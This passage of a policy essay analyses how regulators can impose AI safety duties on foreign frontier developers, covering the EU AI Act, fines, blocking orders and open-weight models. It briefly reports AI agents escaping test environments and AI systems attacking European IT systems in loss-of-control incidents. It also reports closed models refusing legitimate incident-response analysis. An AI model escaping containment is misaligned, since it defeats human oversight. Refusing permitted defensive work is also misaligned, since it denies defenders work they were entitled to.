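Most delays did not cut Europe off from the best available model. The only exception GovAI found was the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU 71 days late. European software firms could use the model through its API from the start.

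Fortune (2025) reported in January that European rules had delayed consumer AI products including Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in the EU and UK at the end of February, less than three months after its US release. Meta went further with its Llama 3.2 models that process images, whose licence gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU.

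These cases fit the inequality fairly well. Companies rarely abandon the European market because it is so big, but they hold back individual products. The cases fit less well with the idea that duties on training change the product everywhere. Data protection law covers what goes into a model, so a European version could require separate training. Yet the companies launched elsewhere first and delayed their European releases, at least until regulators clarified the rules.

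GovAI found no publicly released model that the companies delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to access. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both its widely available Fable model and its restricted Mythos model, and loosening European safety rules would not have prevented that.

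### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

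Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land. None of the leading Chinese developers has signed either. A company that refuses can still sell in the EU if it proves compliance another way, but it should expect stricter checks, according to the French law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

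Meta did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports. Accepting that code while rejecting the one on model development would make sense if compliance costs drove the choice. But Meta attributed its refusal to legal uncertainty, and xAI accepted the safety chapter while rejecting the other two chapters, so the pattern isn't consistent.

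The signatures are weak evidence of how developers would respond to an expensive duty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so signing probably changed their work only modestly. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its existing safety and security practices matched the Code. An affirmative requirement would also let the regulator reject the result, which no company has agreed to by signing.

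Developers have complied poorly even with some duties that are cheap to meet. The Act requires them to publish a summary of the data they used to train each model. In August 2026 the Dublin research group AIAL rated most of the summaries it found as too vague to be useful (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Some developers said they had used the web archive Common Crawl but not which version. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

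These summaries are perhaps the clearest example so far of the Act's worldwide effect on model developers, because anyone can read them. But a developer can publish a vague summary without changing its model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict market access as well as impose fines. That may improve compliance.

### The dispute over costs

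American critics object that the EU's conditions burden the companies that supply most of its AI. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) notes that seven of the 12 developers likely to have trained models above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold are American and one is European. She argues that compliance costs and the threat of fines will leave American companies with less to invest while they compete with China.

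Nagrath's main example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. The Act bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover, including turnover from unrelated businesses. She cites the Act's highest maximum, 7 per cent, but the limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3 per cent would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of its projected AI revenue.

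A fine is not a compliance cost, however, because a company that complies doesn't pay it. The large base is also useful because, if the maximum depended only on European AI revenue, a diversified company could treat the fine as a minor expense and ignore the law.

Nagrath also argues that Chinese companies face no comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe. Their chatbots have only 0.03 per cent of the European market. This difference arises partly because any market-access condition has less effect on a company with few sales to lose. The figure leaves out Chinese models that Europeans download and run themselves. If the developers of those models ignore duties that American companies meet, the complaint about unequal treatment is partly justified, but better enforcement would address it without weakening the rules.

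Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected compliance costs under the original proposal to add 6 to 10 per cent to investment in high-risk systems, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 per cent. The Commission called its estimate a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies were doing none of the required work already. Both estimates concern products such as hiring software, so they are a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier models.

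Under an affirmative requirement, delay would probably cost more than paperwork. Paperwork at 17 per cent of the $174 million training run would cost about $30 million, whereas a three-month delay in the large market would cost Larkfield $750 million. A legislature could reduce the cost of delay by giving the regulator enough staff and a deadline for its decision. It should not treat a missed deadline as approval, because that would move the burden of proof back to the regulator.

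### Models that never enter the market

A market-access condition can cover unreleased models if the developer sells something else in the country. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they had affected the EU. Both companies have European business to protect, which gives them much more reason to answer than a developer with no European customers would have.

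A legislature could make this pressure explicit:

> A developer may offer a model in this country only if it has an approved safety case for every covered model that it or its affiliates train or use, wherever they do so.

This clause would also deter partial withdrawal, because Larkfield could no longer keep selling last year's model while it launched an unapproved one elsewhere. But if Larkfield refused to comply, the regulator would have to take all of the company's models off the market, including ones that hospitals and businesses depend on. Larkfield would know that a regulator might hesitate to do that over a model that nobody in the country uses.

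A market-access clause has no effect on a developer that sells nothing in the country, such as one that serves only its home market, works for a foreign military or gives its weights away. That developer's models can still cause harm across the border. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises says that AI systems have already attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

Withdrawal can therefore leave a country worse off. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that overly strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk. If Larkfield left a small country, hospitals there would lose a model that could find weaknesses in their software, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack those hospitals.

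## Enforcing duties against a developer with no local presence

A market-access condition also has to work on a developer that neither complies nor withdraws. Suppose Larkfield has moved abroad and has no office, staff or bank account in the regulating country, but keeps selling its model there over the internet without an approved safety case. The regulator would normally look for someone who answers for the company, demand information, order Larkfield to correct the breach, fine it, collect the fine and, if all that fails, block the service. It can do everything up to and including imposing the fine by letter, but to collect the money or block the service it needs assets, people or companies within its borders.

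### A local representative

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The written mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model enters the market
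- give information on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- cooperate with the authorities and receive their communications, in addition to the provider or in its place

The representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. The AI Office gets a warning from someone who has seen the documents, but it loses its local contact when it may need to enforce the Act. A drafter could fix this by requiring the representative to keep accepting official letters until the provider appoints a replacement.

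Article 54 exempts providers of free, open-source models with public weights, unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), an English court held that a representative under data protection law was not liable for the foreign company's breaches. Without that liability, law firms and specialist companies can afford to offer representation as a service, but the regulator gains no assets to seize when a provider appoints a representative.

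South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes a similar duty on larger foreign companies. A developer with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as an average of one million daily users there. The representative submits the results of the developer's safety measures, and the developer is responsible if the representative breaks the law in doing so. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which would be a negligible amount for a frontier developer, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

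In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that does not appoint a representative and order it to comply, but the model does not automatically come off the market. A company that plans to ignore the rest of the law can therefore ignore this duty too. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has never appointed the representative that EU data protection law requires, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*. The duty would be more useful if app stores and cloud companies had to check for a registered representative before offering a foreign model.

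### Demanding information and corrections

The AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and require corrections. It sent its first requests within a month of getting these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

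Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies will probably be a better test of the Act's reach, because they had already stayed out of the voluntary process. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mondaq, a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer could face the Act's maximum fine for model providers.

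In September, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents before. No fine or restriction on a general-purpose model seems to have followed so far.

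The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This could help if a developer refuses to cooperate, because a regulator can buy access to Larkfield's model like any other customer. The regulator would learn how the model behaves, but not how Larkfield trained it or protects the weights. Under an affirmative requirement, the missing information counts against Larkfield.

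Other people may also have some of the evidence. Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, can demand information from anyone it believes has it. On 30 October 2026 a court rejected challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). A safety regulator with the same power could question Larkfield's local customers and resellers, or a former engineer who has moved back to the regulator's country.

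### What a fine is worth

The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine is €15 million for any firm with a turnover below €500 million.

| | Large firm | Start-up with no EU assets |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 3 per cent of turnover | $1.2 billion | $30,000 |
| €15 million in dollars | About $17 million | About $17 million |
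| Maximum fine | $1.2 billion | About $17 million |
| What the EU could collect by force | Whatever the firm owns, or its customers owe it, in the EU | Nothing |

The start-up's maximum fine is 17 times its turnover, but it can ignore the letter. The large firm is more exposed, even if it has no European subsidiary, because a court can order its European customers to pay the authorities what they owe the firm. These customers can be anywhere in the EU, because the EU treaties make a Commission fine enforceable in every member state.

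Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which sets the fine, refers to the provider's turnover but not to that of its corporate group. A $40 billion group that kept its models in a subsidiary with almost no sales could therefore argue that the maximum fine was €15 million. The EU courts might reject this argument, since they often treat a group as one enterprise in competition cases, but a drafter should settle the point by writing "group turnover".

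Fines can bring in very little money, as Ofcom has found. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's online safety director, told a House of Lords committee that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that total. Most of the services Ofcom had pursued were small and foreign, and some companies had incorporated in places where the public register contains little information about them.

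Ofcom had more success in changing these companies' behaviour. Only three of the 11 services were still available in Britain without the required protections, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Four had blocked British users, which Ofcom accepts as an alternative to safety measures. Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports that four more pornography providers, which Ofcom later fined £875,000 in total, have also blocked British users.

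That result is less encouraging for AI safety than it looks, because an unsafe model can attack British computers even if it has no British users. Making a pornography site unavailable in Britain, by contrast, protects children there unless they use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country.

### Why foreign courts seldom collect fines

The regulator could ask a court in Larkfield's new home country to collect the fine. The court would probably refuse, because courts traditionally do not enforce other countries' penal laws, a rule the US Supreme Court stated in *The Antelope* (1825). Courts do enforce many foreign judgments in private disputes, such as one over an unpaid invoice, but a fine is owed to the state, which imposes it to punish or deter. A court that collected it would be using its own government's power to carry out another government's policy.

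Treaties mostly keep this distinction. Katten's *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing* points out that Ofcom may find the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments hard to use because it excludes administrative matters. Countries can agree to collect each other's fines, as EU members do for many penalties, but few have done so with countries outside their region.

A case brought by 4chan, an American internet forum that Ofcom has fined, gives some idea of how a US court would react. 4chan asked a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from enforcing the Online Safety Act against it. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 15 September 2026, saying that 4chan was trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*. But he also said that American courts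 generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce penal ones. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes both remarks, though Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and not a neutral source, and the remarks do not bind other courts. The remark about penal judgments would help Larkfield more than the constitutional one, since a demand for a safety case raises fewer free-speech issues than a rule about online content.

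The law could secure payment in advance by requiring foreign developers to provide a guarantee from a local bank before they sell anything. If the bank charged 1 per cent a year, a guarantee for the large firm's maximum fine of $1.2 billion would cost $12 million a year, which a company with $40 billion in turnover could afford. The start-up could probably not get a guarantee for 17 times its turnover at any price, so the regulator would need to set a lower figure for small developers of less dangerous models. A developer that ignores the whole law will not provide a guarantee either, unless its resellers refuse to deal with it until it does.

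### Four test cases

In all four of the best-known examples, a regulator or court tried to make a foreign technology company obey local law, but none involved a safety case.

| Case | Money demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European privacy regulators against Clearview AI | About €96 million in the EU and £7.5 million in Britain | EU fines unpaid; Clearview was still fighting the British one in October 2026 |
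| Italy's privacy regulator against the Chinese developer DeepSeek | None in the January 2025 order, which told DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | App left the Italian app stores; website stayed available |
| Ofcom against 4chan | £540,000, plus daily penalties | 4chan refuses to pay; Ofcom had not blocked it by 20 October 2026 |
| Brazil's Supreme Court against X | 28.6 million reais, about $5 million | X paid, appointed a representative and returned after 39 days |

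Clearview collects photographs from the internet and sells face searches, mainly to police forces. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it between 2022 and 2024. Clearview did not contest most of the decisions, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Regulators have little to threaten it with because it has no physical presence in the EU. In this respect it resembles a developer that trains abroad and sells nothing in the regulating country.

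Britain fined Clearview in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled largely for the regulator in October 2025, but Clearview got permission to appeal two months later, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In October 2026, more than four years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about whether British law applied at all. At the hearing that month, Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

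DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. It later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. Such warnings are easy to add, so the promise shows only that a developer without a local office may accept duties that are easy to meet in order to protect its local business.

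In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. It added £520,000 in March 2026, including £450,000 for having no age checks, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. 4chan is not typical, though. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused.

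X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 during a dispute over orders to block accounts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then suspended the service because X had no legal representative in the country. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and had about 18 million reais moved from the two companies' accounts to the government. This allowed the government to collect X's fine, but it made Starlink pay part of another company's debt. X had more than 20 million Brazilian users, many of whom moved to competitors while it was offline.

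The threat to its business probably mattered more to X than the $5 million. But 4chan is willing to be blocked in Britain, according to Byrne, and Clearview has little European business to lose.

Some regulators and privacy groups are now trying to hold a company's executives personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, and Clearview's executives could face prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that the Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Neither step has much effect while the managers stay out of Europe. But in August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging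 service Telegram, when he landed near Paris, and within a month Telegram said it would give authorities more data about suspected criminals. Personal liability might work better on AI executives and researchers who travel often. It should apply only to those who knowingly order a breach, since otherwise ordinary engineers would have to avoid the country.

### Companies that can cut the developer off

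When a foreign developer ignores a regulator's orders, the regulator can turn to the companies that deliver the developer's service, but each company can stop only part of it.

| Who receives the order | What it stops | What continues | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads and updates of the app | Installed apps, the website and the API | Low; two companies control most phones |
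| Cloud companies | Resale to local customers, or the model itself if it runs on their machines | A model on the developer's own servers or another host | Local firms' software stops working |
| Payment firms | Local subscriptions | Free use, and payments through foreign accounts | Low for the public |
| Network operators | Direct access to the website and API | Access through a VPN or a foreign intermediary | Can block unrelated services |
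| Business customers | Use by law-abiding firms | Use by individuals and criminals | Firms have to replace the model |

Network blocking is the broadest measure and the easiest to get wrong. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Brazil's block on X stopped working for many users when the company began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, whose network also carries millions of other sites. Operators could not block X again for those users until Cloudflare separated its traffic. A network block also fails when a local company runs its app on a foreign server, because only that server contacts Larkfield. In that case the regulator would have to forbid the local company to use the model.

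An incomplete block can still persuade a profit-seeking company to comply. In the earlier example, a large market was worth $4 billion to Larkfield and compliance cost $850 million. Even if Larkfield could ignore the law and never pay a fine, complying would be more profitable once blocking removed more than about 21 per cent of the market's value. Cloud resellers and business customers may account for that much without any network blocking, and most of them will obey an order. This assumes that the regulator would approve the safety case. If Larkfield expects a refusal, it will ignore the law and keep whatever sales the block misses.

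Drafters can learn from Ofcom's difficulties. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to cut off a service, but only while the service is still breaking its safety duties. It cannot get an order because of an unpaid fine alone. Griffiths suggests that Parliament remove both limits, make urgent orders easier to get, and clarify that an order can cover new copies of a blocked site. These changes would make mistakes more likely, so the companies affected should have a quick appeal.

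A safety law could use wording like this:

> No person may resell a covered model in this country, or distribute an app that gives access to it, unless the model's developer has a registered representative and an approved safety case. If a developer breaches this Act or fails to pay a final penalty, a court may order any person who hosts, resells, processes payments for or carries the developer's service to stop doing so in this country. The order covers the same service under another name. Any person affected by the order may ask the court to narrow it.

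These orders work on a service that Larkfield runs. They are much less use against weights that people have already downloaded.

### Resistance from the home state

The developer's own government may also object. President Donald Trump has repeatedly called EU fines on American technology companies "discriminatory" and "unfair", according to Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The threat to limit chip exports would worry any country that wants its own AI data centres. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write the bloc's digital laws, from entering the United States.

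Brazil faced more severe measures. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Moraes and raised the tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent. It objected mainly to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but also cited Brazilian orders to American platforms. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

Such pressure did not stop the European Commission from fining X €120 million in December 2025 and Google €890 million the following July. A small country that depends more on American trade might back down sooner. Governments are also more likely to defend their biggest companies, which are the ones with enough foreign assets for a fine to be collected. A small developer like the start-up gets no such help, but it can already ignore the fine.

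Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would strip foreign regulators of their immunity and let Americans, including companies, sue them over censorship orders, according to a post by Byrne that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. If either bill passed and its final text covered safety orders as well as censorship, a regulator that fined Larkfield after the company moved to the United States might have to defend itself in court there.

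Other states instead restrict the evidence that companies can give foreign authorities. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the Chinese government treated a foreign AI regulator as a law enforcement agency, a Chinese developer might be unable to complete its safety case even if it wanted to.

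A regulator will probably meet less resistance if it limits its orders to what happens on its own territory. Even Byrne, who wants Congress to punish foreign censors, accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan within its borders. An order to stop a training run in Texas would be much harder to defend.

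## Handling open-weight models released from abroad

An order to app stores, resellers or payment firms has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights. Suppose Larkfield, now abroad, posts a new model on a foreign website and lets anyone use it free of charge. Each download is a complete copy, and whoever has one can pass it on without selling it or telling Larkfield. Larkfield cannot recall the copies, and if it discovers a fault later, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

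Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy. A safety case for publishing a model therefore has to show that it would be acceptably safe without its safeguards, whoever has it. This is feasible if the model lacks dangerous abilities but close to impossible if it has them.

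The size of the largest models does little to stop people from downloading and running them. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in under two days. Running it takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means four eight-chip servers. At the rent assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip-hour, those servers cost $80 an hour, which a hospital or a criminal gang can afford. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, fits on a good gaming computer.

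### The leading open models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open models now come from China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, in contrast to American companies' bet on superior hardware. Developers also publish weights to win foreign customers. Uren reports that a product director at the Beijing company Z.ai said it was necessary to be open "right now for people to use our models".

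Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. A month later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Moonshot conceded that Kimi K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

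National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. That figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on the repository Hugging Face build on them. The share of derivatives is probably the better sign of influence, because download counts include repeats.

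Some derivatives of foreign open-weight models have local names. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think is built on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship SEA-LION model moved to a Qwen base. A law that lists foreign models by name would miss both unless it also covered derivatives.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites outside estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had used 10^26 FLOP in training, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, none of these models is a frontier model under the Californian definition, whatever the courts decide about the law's territorial reach. The largest would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. An American proof requirement that kept the 10^26 threshold would therefore have no effect on the foreign open models that Americans use most.

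### How far they trail closed models

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a dangerous ability stays on companies' own servers before anyone can download a model that has it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cyber skills. CAISI compares the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models on a suite of benchmarks. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Chinese open models from April 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

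| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open models against best closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | The top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against an American model of similar overall ability | About 6 months |
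| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models against closed ones, on several measures | 4 to 7 months |

Assessments of Kimi K3 differ partly because they test different skills. The model did very well at building web pages, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it is far behind those models at writing software exploits. CAISI based its preliminary cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so that score is less certain than the others.

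The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for. It finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four months, the result would be close to CAISI's eight. But private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which can degrade their performance.

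The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2. The six months in the table apparently run to CAISI's assessment in July rather than to GLM-5.2's release. CAISI's comparisons also cover only released models, so the lag behind what OpenAI or Anthropic uses internally must be longer.

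It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range was six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, which suggests that the lag has shrunk, but Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a three-month average suggests otherwise. A regulator that wants to know how soon hackers will have a given skill should use the estimate for that skill and plan for the short end of the range.

### The European exemption for open models

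Offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the EU market, just as selling it does, but a provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the duties that follow. According to the European Commission, such a provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

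To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a research-only licence would not qualify. The provider also may not monetise the model.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers have the same duties as the provider of a closed model, including reporting incidents and protecting the model against theft. A Chinese developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model is therefore presumed to have the full set of duties, even if it releases the model under the MIT licence.

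Several of those duties fit open models badly. Protecting the weights against theft only makes sense until they are published. The developer must report incidents but has no records from the machines where other people run its model. The Act could have dealt with this by requiring more evidence before publication, as an affirmative safety requirement would.

### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with its Llama 3.2 image models. Such a licence cannot count as free and open-source under the Commission's conditions, because it does not let everyone use the model. But the developer does not need the open-source exemption if it has not placed the model on the EU market.

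Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, publishes the weights and clearly excludes the EU. A software company in Munich builds the model into a product and sells it to German hospitals. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Munich company becomes the model's provider, and because the model is above the threshold, the company must also meet the obligations for systemic risk. It probably can't afford the work that the Act requires of a frontier developer.

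It would also be using the model without a licence, so Larkfield could sue. Few reputable companies would accept both risks, so the exclusion keeps most of them from using the model. A private person in Munich can still download it, though, and nobody becomes the provider if that person only runs it at home.

The rule also depends on what counts as a clear exclusion. Larkfield could exclude Europe in its licence but still allow downloads from European addresses and sell technical support to European firms. A drafter should recognise an exclusion only if the developer acts on it, at least by blocking downloads from the country and refusing business there. Users can easily get around blocking, but requiring it would stop a developer from relying on the licence's wording alone.

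### Repositories and cloud hosts

Most people get open models from a few repositories, the best known being Hugging Face. The United States could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take a model down or to hold an upload until the developer shows an approved safety case. Other countries could demand that it block the model's page for local users.

Holding a model before release is far more effective than removing it afterwards, because no copies have yet spread. But a foreign developer can upload its model elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's repository, ModelScope, and users can share the files among themselves. Altered copies are also hard to catch, because a repository can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint but not one that somebody has trained a little further. If a regulator banned a model family as popular as Qwen, Hugging Face would have to trace thousands of derivatives,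 many of them harmless.

A company that offers a foreign open model as a paid service is easier to regulate because it knows which model it is running, has customers and a bank account, and can switch the model off. Z.ai's models are available on Amazon's cloud service in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies also host the models that people use through OpenRouter. A law could forbid hosts from offering a covered model without an approved safety case, and the larger hosts would obey.

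Renting out bare servers is different, because the cloud company may not know what its customer runs on them. A rule on training runs might start at clusters a thousand times larger than the 32 chips in the earlier example. If the regulator lowered the threshold to 32 chips, it would receive reports on a huge number of ordinary businesses.

### Firms that build products on the model

A regulator can impose requirements on a hospital software company that uses Larkfield's model, even if it can't impose them on Larkfield. The company can't supply a complete safety case, but the regulator can partly make up for this by downloading the published weights and examining them, which requires no one's permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025 and found security shortcomings. It has since tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

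The regulator could test each important open model once and publish the result, so that businesses would not have to repeat the work. A clause might read:

> No person may offer a covered open-weight model to others in this country as a service, or build it into a product for sale here, unless the regulator has listed it as acceptably safe for that use. The same applies to any model substantially derived from it. The regulator must begin testing a widely used model within 30 days of its publication. Any person may submit evidence. Incident response and security research are exempt.

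Under this clause, an untested model stays off the list, so the burden of proof does not move to the state. The regulator still pays much of the cost, which subsidizes developers that ignore the law. It could recover some of that money by charging hosts fees.

Tests may miss an ability that appears only with better tools or further training, and users can remove any safeguards the regulator adds. Listing a model only for a specific use helps, since a model that would be too dangerous to publish may still be safe inside a product that only summarises medical records, but the listing doesn't undo the model's publication.

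It can also be hard to find out which model a product contains, because companies may not know or may prefer not to say. It is sometimes possible, however. According to National Law Review, South Korea dropped Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not the company's own. The law should require firms to keep a record of the base model and make it an offence to falsify that record.

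### Public bodies and critical infrastructure

Governments have the most control over their own purchases. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the China FIREWALL Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced on 1 October 2026. The bill would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on those models, so an American firm could lose its federal customers by choosing a Chinese base model.

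Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The ban would also cover models that developers derive from those models through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A safety law could use that definition almost unchanged.

Neither proposal tests whether a model is safe, so both would exclude a small, harmless Chinese model and permit a dangerous American one. They may still change the wider market. Zhou expects that contractors and firms in regulated industries may reduce their use of Chinese models generally. As of October 2026, no comparable ban applied to private companies.

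A law could extend a purchasing rule to power companies, hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure. The strongest objection comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the intrusion with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Uren reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It did not have to send any sensitive data outside the company. A strict ban would deny defenders this option while attackers could still use it, so the sample clause exempts incident response.

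### What foreign developers need

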